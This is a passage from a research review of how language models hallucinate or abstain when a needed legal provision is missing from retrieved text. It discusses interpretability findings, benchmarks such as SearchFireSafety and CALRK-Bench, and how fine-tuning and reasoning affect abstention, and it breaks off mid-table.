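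Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, offers a more formal objection. He treats an answer as the outcome of an auction among parts of the model, each with some knowledge. Under certain conditions, such as when the parts contest the same fact, he proves that no way of combining them can meet four requirements at once:

- report what the parts contain truthfully;
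- add no confidence beyond what they supply;
- keep every relevant part contributing;
- give the best answer the knowledge allows.

The proof concerns excess confidence, so even a guess that turns out to be true can violate the requirements. The proof also doesn't predict how often a model will invent a rule, which is what a legal user needs to know. His distinction between support and truth is more useful for law. No signal inside a model can guarantee in every case that an answer is true, but a separate check can compare the answer with the evidence supplied, and he proves when such a check is possible.

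Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further limit of the incentive account, which is that their scoring recognises only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A grader using these categories would probably treat a partial answer as an abstention. An answer that stated the one-thirtieth test and named the missing article would then get the same zero as a bare "I don't know". Training models for legal work would also need to reward the useful part of such an answer.

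### A familiar name can suppress "I can't answer"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, by building an imitation of it that is easier to interpret. The imitation contains 30 million *features*, units that often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a sport. They traced how features raise or lower one another's activity, then checked the results by turning features up or down in the original model.

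When researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it didn't recognise the name and replied with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and these appear to be on by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features linked to known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

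Interventions support this account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning the same features down in the question about Jordan sometimes produced a response that suggested uncertainty.

The most relevant case for law is one in which the model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and when the researchers weakened them enough, the model refused to answer. Apparently it recognised him but had no reliable memory of his papers. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name a paper.

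Familiar legal terms may have the same effect. "Building Act" and "floor area" probably occur often in the training text of a model that handles Korean well. If they suppress the "can't answer" features as Karpathy's name did, the model may answer even though it has neither the text of Article 119 nor a reliable memory of it. The most plausible continuation might be a related rule, such as the inner-wall measurement that Korean law uses for apartments. Further training on legal text could make more such terms familiar without supplying the missing rule.

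This application is untested. Lindsey and colleagues asked short questions about people, without any retrieved documents. A page of statute in the prompt might activate the same features or different ones. An experiment described later compares a missing provision with unrelated legal text, which is one way to see whether legal-looking material alone encourages an answer.

This account of the mechanism is incomplete even for people's names. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an interesting effect. The researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. The results show that this mechanism exists in one model, but not how many invented answers it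 explains.

### Copying from the prompt and recalling from training

Suppression of "can't answer" would explain why a model starts to answer, but not whether the content comes from the prompt or from what the model learned in training. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure these two sources separately in Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from 2023.

A language model has many layers, each with two main parts. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier words, including those in the retrieved documents. Some, called copying heads, tend to carry words from one place to another. *Feed-forward networks* transform the information at each position, and researchers believe they store much of what the model learned in training.

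The researchers calculated two scores for each word the model produced. For the context score, they took the tenth of the retrieved words to which an attention head gave most weight, averaged their internal representations into $e$, and compared the result with the representation $x_n$ of the new word. For the knowledge score, they compared the model's predicted next words before and after a feed-forward network had made its contribution:

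$$\text{context score} = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\lVert e \rVert\,\lVert x_n \rVert}, \qquad \text{knowledge score} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}}\right).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The context score is high when the new word is close in meaning to the retrieved text, and the knowledge score is high when the feed-forward network changed the prediction a lot.

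They applied both scores to RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked the hallucinations. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores in truthful responses than in hallucinated ones. Knowledge scores in the later layers were higher in hallucinated responses. Usually the heads had attended to the right text, but the model lost the information while writing. These are correlations, and the context score is a rough proxy, since a sentence can closely resemble a statute and still misstate its rule.

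Sun and colleagues also disrupted the copying heads and amplified the later feed-forward networks, then measured how this changed the probability the model gave to truthful responses. The effect was much larger than when they did the same to other parts of the model. This shows that the chosen parts matter for truthful responses, which is slightly different from showing that they produce the invented ones. In a more direct test, the researchers strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward networks when the scores suggested a hallucination. This reduced hallucinations to some extent in three Llama models, as judged by GPT-4o.

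All of these tests gave the model accurate, relevant documents that contained the text it needed. When Article 119 is missing, the model has no measurement rule to copy, so it must recall the rule from memory or guess it from the wording of the fire decree. Any definite answer, including the correct one, would then probably have a low context score and a high knowledge score. Such scores might therefore help detect unsupported answers, but they are a poor test for false ones.

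Copying could make the answer more misleading. The fire decree contains the words "Article 119", so a model could copy the reference and attach a rule it recalled from elsewhere. The reader would see a correct citation next to an unsupported rule. *ReDeEP* did not test for this.

### When the prompt and the model's memory disagree

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues recorded what models answered from memory, then gave them evidence that contradicted those answers. The models often accepted the new evidence if it was coherent and convincing. But when the prompt contained evidence for both answers, they tended to favour the one that matched their memory.

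In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov and colleagues (2024) used real documents to correct answers that models had got wrong from memory. Models accepted the correction more often than earlier experiments with artificial documents had suggested, but less often when their original wrong answer also appeared in the document.

Both studies varied the documents to test how models respond to conflicting text. A partly retrieved statute is different because it may contain nothing that contradicts the model's memory. The fire decree doesn't state how to measure floor area, so it can't correct a model that remembers the inner-wall rule. If the search also returned the apartment provision, the prompt would seem to confirm that memory. Xie and colleagues found that models prefer evidence that agrees with their memory, and that preference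 would then favour the wrong measurement. Neither study tested this prediction about legal text.

### Do models read a supplied tax statute or remember it?

*Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from law, using SARA, a set of questions about American tax provisions. Some questions ask whether a statement about a case is true, and others ask for the exact tax due. SARA has been public since 2020, so models may have seen its questions and answers in training, a problem known as *contamination*.

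To check for this, the researchers showed each model an original passage from SARA among several paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. After adjustment for chance and for the models' preference for certain positions in the list, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90 per cent and GPT-4o between 24 and 29 per cent. Models with higher scores generally did better on SARA's true-or-false questions. But they were often newer and more capable too, and the researchers note that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

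They then altered numbers in the tax rules and supplied the altered rules in the prompt. In a second version, they kept the rules but altered the numbers in the cases, and in a third they made both changes. The table shows the average accuracy of the 12 models, calculated from their individual results.

| Type of question | Original | Rules changed | Cases changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
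| True or false, with a calculation | 93% | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Exact amount of tax | 58% | 56% | 53% | 50% |

Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that contamination had inflated the original scores. The drop on true-or-false questions supports this conclusion, especially as paraphrasing a separate set of cases without changing any numbers made almost no difference. But the drop doesn't show that models ignored the supplied statute and applied the real one from memory. In the version with changed cases, the real tax rules still applied, so remembering them would not have hurt accuracy, yet it fell just as much. Models that had memorised particular questions and answers would produce this pattern. The new false statements may also have been harder to recognise as false, because many gave an amount only 1 to 5 per cent away from the correct one.

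The questions about exact amounts are a better test of whether models read the statute. A model that applied the real rates instead of the altered ones would usually get the wrong amount, so models that got the right amount must usually have worked from the altered text. Changing the rules lowered average accuracy by only about two points. The effect varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4 fell from 49 to 30 per cent, which could mean that it relied more on memory, while GPT-4o rose from 10 to 20. With about a hundred questions, chance may explain some of these differences.

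The researchers also had models translate each case into a formal language, then used an ordinary computer program to apply the rules. Accuracy on the true-or-false questions stayed at about 94 per cent when the rules changed. This suggests that the models understood the facts of the cases but had difficulty applying the rules. However, the program had a complete set of correct rules, which a legal search often fails to return.

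The models answering directly also had every relevant provision in the prompt. The results therefore suggest that models can follow a supplied tax rule even when it differs from the real one. These tests can't show whether a model would fall back on the rule it remembers when a provision is missing and the prompt contains no competing rule.

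## How often do models abstain when a needed provision is withheld?

On SearchFireSafety, the Korean benchmark that contains the windowless-floor question, five models abstained on 43 to 72 per cent of questions when the prompt lacked a provision needed for the answer. On the rest, they picked a definite answer, against instructions. Chae and colleagues, who built the benchmark, also found that extra training on legal text made two models abstain less, though it is unclear whether the legal content was the cause.

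### From two provisions to one question

Each question comes from a pair of provisions, A and B, in which A leaves a detail to B. The researchers had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that a reader could answer from A and B together but not from A alone. Of the resulting 5,091 questions, the researchers dropped 562 because of formatting errors or phrases such as "According to the text provided". They then checked the rest themselves and removed 1,076 that were answerable from A alone and 58 that were unanswerable even with both provisions, which left 3,395.

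GPT-4o had therefore broken the main rule in almost a quarter of the questions that reached this check. The researchers work in data science, not fire-safety law, so they may have missed a few more such questions. A model that read A correctly would lose the point on any they missed.

Each model faced the questions under three conditions:

- **no documents**, which tests what the model knows from training;
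- **full context**, with both A and B in the prompt;
- **partial context**, with A only.

The model received the same instructions with full and partial context. It had to use only the supplied text and, if the answer was not there, choose the option that the answer could not be determined. With no documents, it had to pick the most appropriate option and could still abstain. Every reply had to be a single number.

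Chae and colleagues call a model safe if, when it sees a question $q$ with provision A alone, it satisfies

$$P(\text{abstain} \mid q, A) > P(y \mid q, A)$$

for any invented specific answer $y$. Their results record only the option chosen. A model that gave abstention a probability of 30 per cent and every other option 25 or less would pass, but one that gave abstention 30 and a wrong measurement 35 would fail. A small change in a model's leanings could therefore change its choice on many questions.

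### Results for five models

Exaone and HyperClovaX are Korean models, and Qwen3 is Chinese. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. All results are percentages of the 3,395 questions.

| Model | No documents: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Full context: correct | Wrong | Abstained | Partial context: abstained (correct) | Gave an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
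| HyperClovaX-14B | 65.1 | 30.5 | 4.4 | 84.5 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 43.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.3 | 36.9 | 6.8 | 79.5 | 14.9 | 5.7 | 51.3 | 48.7 |
| Exaone 3.5-7.8B | 58.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 81.7 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 52.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.5 | 26.5 | 13.0 | 86.1 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.6 | 18.5 | 14.9 | 85.2 | 1.3 | 13.4 | 72.1 | 27.9 |

Taking B out of the prompt, with the instructions unchanged, raised the models' abstention rates by 38 to 59 percentage points. But HyperClovaX still gave a definite answer to more than 1,900 questions that could not be answered from the supplied text. With this many questions, the sampling error in each figure is less than two points, so Exaone and Qwen3-8B are too close to rank.

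These are also all revealed gaps, since A always refers to the missing text. Models would probably abstain less when the gap is hidden.

### Why the abstention rate alone doesn't rank the models

A model that always chose "cannot be determined" would score 100 per cent with partial context but would be useless. Some of GPT-4o's lead comes from a general tendency to abstain, since it also abstained on 13.4 per cent of the questions when it had all the text it needed. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a much smaller study, similarly found that GPT-4o declined 10 per cent of answerable questions when given an instruction to abstain.

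Needless abstentions alone can't rank the models either, because a model could avoid them by never abstaining. Combining the two abstention rates helps, but the ranking depends on how they are combined. GPT-4o has the larger difference between its rates, 59 points against 50 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B has the larger ratio, since it abstained about 12 times as often with partial context as with full context, compared with about five times for GPT-4o.

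*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues that a fair comparison requires holding fixed the share of questions answered. Chae and colleagues tested each model at only one setting. They could have adjusted how readily each model abstains until all five answered the same share of full-context questions, then compared their partial-context results.

A user who knows how much harm each kind of error does can still choose between the models. Given 100 questions with full context and 100 with partial context, GPT-4o would give about 26 fewer wrong or unsupported answers than Qwen3-32B, but about nine more needless abstentions. Qwen3-32B would be the better choice only if a needless abstention were nearly three times as harmful as a wrong or unsupported answer. If the search never missed anything, the two would be about even, since GPT-4o would give eight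 fewer wrong answers but abstain nine more times. For most legal uses, GPT-4o looks like the safest of the five.

GPT-4o's margin may be inflated, though, because it also wrote the questions. Writing them involved judging what A left open, and the test required the same judgement again. Its needless abstentions show that its judgements weren't always consistent, but the other models had to match GPT-4o's judgement of what was missing.

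The multiple-choice format could also make these rates higher than they would be in ordinary use, because a list that includes "cannot be determined" presents abstention as an option, while a tenant's question does not. On the other hand, a model that can reply only with a number cannot give a useful partial answer.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are well behind those now in use. No one seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on newer models, so the percentages are not estimates for current systems.

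### True answers that count as errors

The main objection to these results is that a model may remember the missing rule and choose the correct option, yet still be marked wrong for not abstaining. Chae and colleagues could have counted correct and incorrect answers separately, since each question has a known correct option, but they report only the total.

The results without documents allow a rough estimate. When GPT-4o chose a definite answer from memory, it was right 78 per cent of the time (66.6 out of 85.1). If its definite answers were equally accurate with partial context, only about 6 per cent of all its responses would have been false, not 27.9. The same calculation for the other models gives this:

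| Model | Gave an answer in partial context | Definite answers that were right with no documents | Estimated false answers in partial context |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperClovaX-14B | 57.0% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7% | 60% | 19% |
| Exaone 3.5-7.8B | 47.7% | 69% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6% | 70% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 27.9% | 78% | 6% |

The true figures could be lower if models mostly disobeyed the instruction when they were sure of the rule. They could be higher if provision A steered models towards a plausible wrong option. Some right answers also did not come from memory. Guessing among the four substantive options in the windowless-floor example would succeed a quarter of the time, and an option's wording can hint that it is correct. For example, "Centerlines of walls, columns, or similar partitions" sounds more like a statute than "the sum of areas of all rooms" does.

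The argument for counting these answers as correct is that they help the user. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) uses a scoring rule of this kind, under which the trained model should answer the questions the original model answered correctly and abstain on the rest. Under this rule, GPT-4o should have answered at least the two thirds of questions it got right with no documents, and many of the abstentions scored as correct were unnecessary.

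One reason for the strict rule is that the instructions told the models to use only the supplied text, so an answer from memory disobeys them even when it is true. Such an answer also leaves a lawyer with nothing to check, and a model that gives the right answer may be unable to identify the provision that supports it. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) found signs of this in tests on Taiwanese law. When the prompt allowed models to decline to cite, three of the four named an exact article only about 5 per cent of the time, but 85.7 per cent of their responses still referred to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code".

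The strict rule is right for a system that promises answers grounded in retrieved law. But it measures unsupported answers, which Chae and colleagues call hallucinations, and many readers will take that word to mean false answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* also calls any answer without evidence a hallucination, but is clearer about the measure's limits. It describes its results as measuring "abstention enforcement", or how well a system follows a rule against answering without evidence.

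### More training on legal text

In *continued pretraining*, developers resume training a finished model on next-word prediction, using only documents from a field such as law, to teach it the field's vocabulary and content. The training includes no questions or graded answers.

Chae and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using a legal corpus. They used LoRA, which leaves most of the original weights unchanged and trains a smaller set of corrections to them. They added large corrections throughout the 8B model, but much smaller ones to the 32B model, and only in two components of its attention layers. They also adjusted the layers that convert words into numbers and back in both models. To protect the models' general knowledge, they set a high weight decay, which pulls the trained values towards zero.

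After the training, both models did better with no documents and with full context. They abstained less with partial context, where they had previously abstained on 51.3 and 54.4 per cent of questions. The researchers show these results in a chart, but their text gives only the direction of each change. The published version of July 2026, *Evaluating Structure-Aware Retrieval and Safety in Statute-Centric Legal QA*, keeps the conclusion that models adapted to a domain are more likely to hallucinate when key evidence is missing.

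The researchers think legal training "sharpens in-domain fluency and answer commitment" and makes models overconfident when the evidence is incomplete. The effect appeared in two models with very different settings, so it is less likely to be an accident of one configuration, but the researchers' explanation for it is harder to accept as it stands.

All three changes could have happened just because the models became less willing to abstain. The benchmark always gives a point for abstaining with partial context, and never with no documents or full context. A model that abstained less in all three conditions could therefore score higher with no documents and with full context, and lower with partial context, without learning any law. Qwen3-32B originally abstained on 13.0 per cent of questions when it had no documents. If it had answered all of those and got half of them right, its accuracy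 would have risen by 6.5 percentage points.

Alternatively, if the training text contained the withheld provisions, the models may have learned them, and some of the new "hallucinations" would be correct answers from memory. Separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training would help to distinguish these explanations, but Chae and colleagues give that breakdown only for the original models.

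In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on Bangladeshi law. They report that legal fine-tuning can improve accuracy without improving how models use the law in the prompt.

### Did the models forget the instruction?

To abstain in this test, a model has to follow an instruction to choose "cannot be determined" if the text doesn't contain the answer. Continued pretraining can weaken its ability to do this. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that a model that has already learned to follow instructions loses much of that skill when developers continue pretraining it. A likely reason, given in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026), is that raw documents look nothing like the conversations used to train the model as an assistant.

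Chae and colleagues probably trained the assistant versions of Qwen3, since the developer publishes the untuned models under names that end in "Base". The models can't have lost the ability to follow instructions altogether, because their full-context accuracy rose, which required them to choose from the list. But they may have become less likely to check whether the text supports the option they pick.

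Missing context seems to be a weak point in training. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tracked abstention through the post-training stages of Tülu, an assistant model whose training is openly documented. Abstention tended to improve in most scenarios. When the context lacked information needed for the answer, however, abstention got worse, dropping sharply during fine-tuning on example responses. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such prompts. Barely practised skills might also be among the first to fade with further training, although nobody has shown this for Qwen3.

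There is a fairly cheap way to test the explanation. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* recommends training the base model on the new text, then adding back the difference between the assistant's weights and the original base weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}}^{\text{legal}} + (\theta_{\text{assistant}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

This is meant to preserve both the new knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. If a Qwen3-8B built this way knew as much law but abstained as often as the original, the most likely cause of the drop in abstention would be a loss of instruction-following ability. If it still abstained less, the authors' explanation would be more plausible.

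A second test would be to retrain the model to abstain. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that ten steps of training on a single unlabelled example can teach reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, to abstain when a problem lacks necessary information. If the model trained on legal text recovered that quickly, that training had probably suppressed its ability to abstain without removing it.

### Would any new text have the same effect?

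Chae and colleagues did not train a comparison model on non-legal text, so their experiment can't show whether the legal content of the training text contributed to the drop in abstention. The same training on novels might have reduced abstention just as much.

Before this benchmark appeared, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions and answers and varied the share of facts that were new to the model (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024). The models learned the new facts more slowly than examples consistent with what they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion.

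In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested the models on other facts known before fine-tuning. A small Qwen model's accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown ones. When the researchers trained the model only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent, so the drop was caused by the new facts rather than by fine-tuning itself.

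Kaplan and colleagues also found that models forgot facts about real entities after learning facts about invented ones with realistic names. For example, after learning that the fictional "Bergadena" is in Greece, a model made mistakes about cities such as Milan. When the invented entities had random codes for names, the models forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly damage old ones that resemble them. If the same is true of statutes, learning one rule on floor area could corrupt a model's memory of another, and legal codes contain many similar rules.

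This mechanism doesn't explain the Korean result very well. In these experiments, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model used to get right without documents, whereas Chae and colleagues' models did better without documents. As *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) observes, earlier research focused mainly on questions without supporting text, so it provides little evidence about what a model does when given only part of a statute.

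A finding by Kaplan and colleagues bears on whether the trained models were recalling the withheld provisions. When they updated only a model's attention layers, it learned just 1 per cent of the new facts. Chae and colleagues trained only the attention components and word layers of Qwen3-32B. If the same is true of that model, it learned few new provisions, and most of its extra definite answers were not recalled from the missing text. The comparison is loose, because Kaplan and colleagues used a much smaller model and question-answer pairs.

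Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) come closest to a non-legal control in *SEAT*. They fine-tuned two assistant models that could already admit ignorance, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on one of three sets of new facts. Two sets were synthetic, and the third came from news stories published after the models' training. They then asked questions the models could not be expected to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, human raters found no appropriate admissions of ignorance in either model with any of the three sets. After fine-tuning with LoRA, the rate was between 0 and 15 per cent.

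Kevin Farrell announced the death of Pope Francis on 21 April 2025. In one case, the original Llama model replied that it had no information about a death announced by Farrell on that date. After LoRA fine-tuning on unrelated synthetic facts, it incorrectly named Ringo Starr as the person who had died.

So training can destroy abstention even when the training data contains no legal content. But these models memorised question-answer pairs almost perfectly, and every pair gave a definite answer. *KARL* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning which ignores abstention suppresses it completely. Continued pretraining on statutes does not pair questions with definite answers, so its effects may be milder. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting after continued pretraining on a specialised field, though it measured lost knowledge,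 not lost abstention.

The missing control is not hard to design. It would train one copy of Qwen3 on statutes and another on the same amount of ordinary Korean prose, then compare how often each abstains with partial context. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) made a similar comparison by continuing the pretraining of models on junk Twitter posts, better posts or general web text. On RULER, which tests handling of long documents, the models scored 71.0 after junk posts, 89.7 after better posts and 90.3 after web text, so the kind of text made a large difference to that skill.

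Developers of legal models can already reduce the risk. Shen and colleagues kept admissions of ignorance at 95 per cent or higher by updating only a small part of the model and penalising it for changing its responses when they replaced the subject of a training example with a made-up name. *LegalMidm* (2026), which describes a Korean legal model, reports that mixing general text into continued pretraining improved performance on its tasks, but does not report a benefit for abstention.

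The usual checks for damage from fine-tuning would not reveal that a model had stopped abstaining. *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026) fine-tuned two models on German law and found their scores on the general tests ARC and MMLU stable or slightly better. Every question on those tests has an answer, so a model would lose no points by never abstaining.

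## Is part of the law worse than the wrong law, and does more reasoning help?

In a small Korean test, most models were worse at identifying what was missing when given part of the law they needed than when given only a plausible but wrong statute, though the difference could be due to chance. More reasoning made some models more likely to treat incomplete law as complete, but also less likely to request law they didn't need, so their overall judgement did not get worse.

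### Choosing the next statute

Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) built 279 multiple-choice questions for *CALRK-Bench* from 22 real questions that people had asked the Korea Legal Aid Corporation. For each one, the model sees the person's question and some "already referenced law", and must choose which provision to consult next. Three options are further statutes, and the fourth is that no additional legal reference is needed.

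In one example, a retired worker never received retirement pay, and the company has since entered bankruptcy. The worker asks whether to claim the money through the bankruptcy procedure or whether the company must pay at any time. The prompt supplies Article 475 of the bankruptcy act, which makes "estate claims" payable at any time. This answers the question only if retirement pay is an estate claim, and Article 473 defines the scope of that term. The model can choose a labour-law deadline for paying departing workers, a definition from commercial law, Article 473, or no further reference.

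The questions come in three versions:

- **sufficient** (49 questions): the prompt has every statute the answer needs, so the right choice is "no additional legal reference";
- **partial** (107 questions): the prompt has some of the needed statutes, and a missing one is among the options;
- **insufficient** (123 questions): the prompt has only a wrong statute, and a needed one is among the options.

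To find convincing wrong statutes, the researchers collected 731 provisions that courts had cited alongside the right ones. They kept the 370 that led GPT-5 to the opposite conclusion from the right statute.

The task tests whether a model recognises a gap, which is easier than abstaining unprompted because the answer options indicate that law may be missing and list the candidate statutes. These options helped GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting. Every wrong statute misled it when it had to answer "possible" or "impossible", but when it could choose a further statute instead, it picked the right one 75 per cent of the time.

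### Part of the law against the wrong law

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash have a setting that controls how much reasoning they produce before answering. Jung and colleagues compared the "minimal" and "low" settings for this task. Qwen3-30B comes in two versions, an *instruct* model that answers directly and a *thinking* model that reasons first. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, and random guessing would score 25%.

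| Model | Sufficient | Partial | Insufficient (wrong statute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 88.5 | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 97.3 | 65.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 100.0 | 63.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 99.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.3 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B instruct | 32.7 | 75.7 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3-30B thinking | 87.8 | 65.4 | 71.5 |

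In every row except Qwen3-30B instruct, the score is lower with part of the law than with the wrong law. The bankruptcy example suggests why. Article 475 is the right law and seems to settle the matter, whereas a statute on another subject may show that the search went wrong.

The evidence for this is weak, however. With so few questions, chance could produce a difference of up to about 12 points between the two columns, and the largest difference is 10.5. The real uncertainty is greater because the questions are variations on 22 consultations. Several models show the same pattern, but this doesn't strengthen the evidence much because they all answered the same questions. The partial questions may also just be harder, since they come only from consultations that need at least two statutes, while the others can come from simpler consultations.

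### Does reasoning hide the gap?

Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning tends to lower accuracy when the law is incomplete. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 71.7 to 65.1 per cent, or about seven questions, and Qwen3-30B's thinking version got 11 fewer questions right than its instruct version. Telling the instruct model to work step by step lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, and the same instruction lowered Llama's by 1.8. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception and gained about one point. The researchers suggest that models reason from the knowledge they have and become overconfident, so they fail to detect that they need more.

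Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-30B instruct tends to ask for another statute whether or not one is missing. It did so in 33 of the 49 questions with sufficient law, while the thinking version made that mistake in only six. A model with this habit will do well on partial questions, because something is always missing there.

The average of the sufficient and partial scores weights the two situations equally. With reasoning, it rises from 54.2 to 76.6 per cent for Qwen3-30B and from 80.1 to 81.2 per cent for GPT-5. By this measure, reasoning made Qwen much better at telling complete law from incomplete law and left GPT-5 about the same. Both models also became more likely to call the law complete, which is enough to explain their lower partial scores.

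The published average scores can't settle the question because they combine two kinds of error. When the legal text is incomplete, a model may fail to detect the gap, or it may detect the gap and pick the wrong statute to fill it. If reasoning mainly increased the second kind of error, it didn't keep models from detecting the gap.

Which version of Qwen is better depends on what happens after a request. For every 100 questions of each type, the thinking version would make about ten more errors with partial law and 55 fewer needless requests. The instruct version is therefore better if an error with partial law is more than about five times as harmful as a needless request. That is plausible when a request only triggers another search, but the thinking version looks better if each request means turning away a tenant.

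More reasoning clearly helped with a different task in the same benchmark, in which the model must determine when a case arose for the old or new law to produce a given outcome. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7 per cent with minimal reasoning to 58.7 with low and 63.0 with high.

### Readiness and discrimination

*Signal detection theory* separates a model's ability to tell two situations apart from its general readiness to respond in one way. Let $H$ be the share of cases needing abstention in which the model abstains, and $F$ the share of other cases in which it abstains needlessly. Then

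$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H) + z(F)\bigr],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes the cases better, and a higher $c$ means it is more reluctant to abstain.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, $d'$ hardly changed, from 1.27 to 1.32, but $c$ rose from 0.49 to 0.76. Under the formulas, the newer model would abstain in about 46 per cent of the cases that called for it, down from 56, and in about 8 per cent of the cases that didn't, down from 13. A test that counted only the needed abstentions would show a ten-point decline, even though the newer model told the two kinds of case apart about as well as the older one. The study attributes the pattern to training that rewards action.

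### What other tests of reasoning found

Most claims that reasoning harms abstention go back to *AbstentionBench*, which found that abstention fell by an average of 24 per cent after *reasoning fine-tuning*, extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. Its 20 datasets include ambiguous questions, false premises and mathematics problems with key facts removed, but none is about law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* nevertheless uses the figure to argue that the training that raises scores on legal benchmarks may make models worse for people without lawyers, who often leave out facts.

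The 24 per cent comes from only two pairs of models. The first is Llama 3.3 70B and a version of it trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, and the second is Qwen 2.5 32B and its reasoning version, s1.1. The figure also measures recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, so it can't separate poorer judgement from greater readiness to answer. The F1 score, which also counts needless abstentions, fell too, but the models seldom abstained needlessly, so F1 would mostly follow recall.

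The benchmark also varied how long the models could reason. The researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments). Longer reasoning improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention got worse on one set of mathematics problems and did not improve on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with six pairs of instruct and reasoning models. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing. Overall, the instruct models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were better at answering. This difference is consistent with reasoning training making models readier to answer.

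Models' reasoning suggests that they often detect missing information. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. *AbstentionBench* found expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning of models that then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models detect internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

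Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small models with rewards for correct answers and abstentions, and a penalty for reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7 per cent on average, the reasoning became 44 per cent shorter, and the models could still answer the questions that had answers. The harm from reasoning training therefore seems to depend on what developers reward, at least for the general-knowledge and mathematics questions in this test.

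### The effect changes when models have documents

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 models with reasoning on and off, both with and without retrieved documents, which *AbstentionBench* did not provide. It used the video game Minecraft, whose public wiki records when each item was added. The models could search only a copy of the wiki from March 2025, and 300 questions were about later additions. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour gives, but the March 2025 pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour.

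The table shows how often five of the models correctly acknowledged that they lacked the answer, in per cent.

| Model | No documents: reasoning off | On | Related documents: reasoning off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 63.4 |
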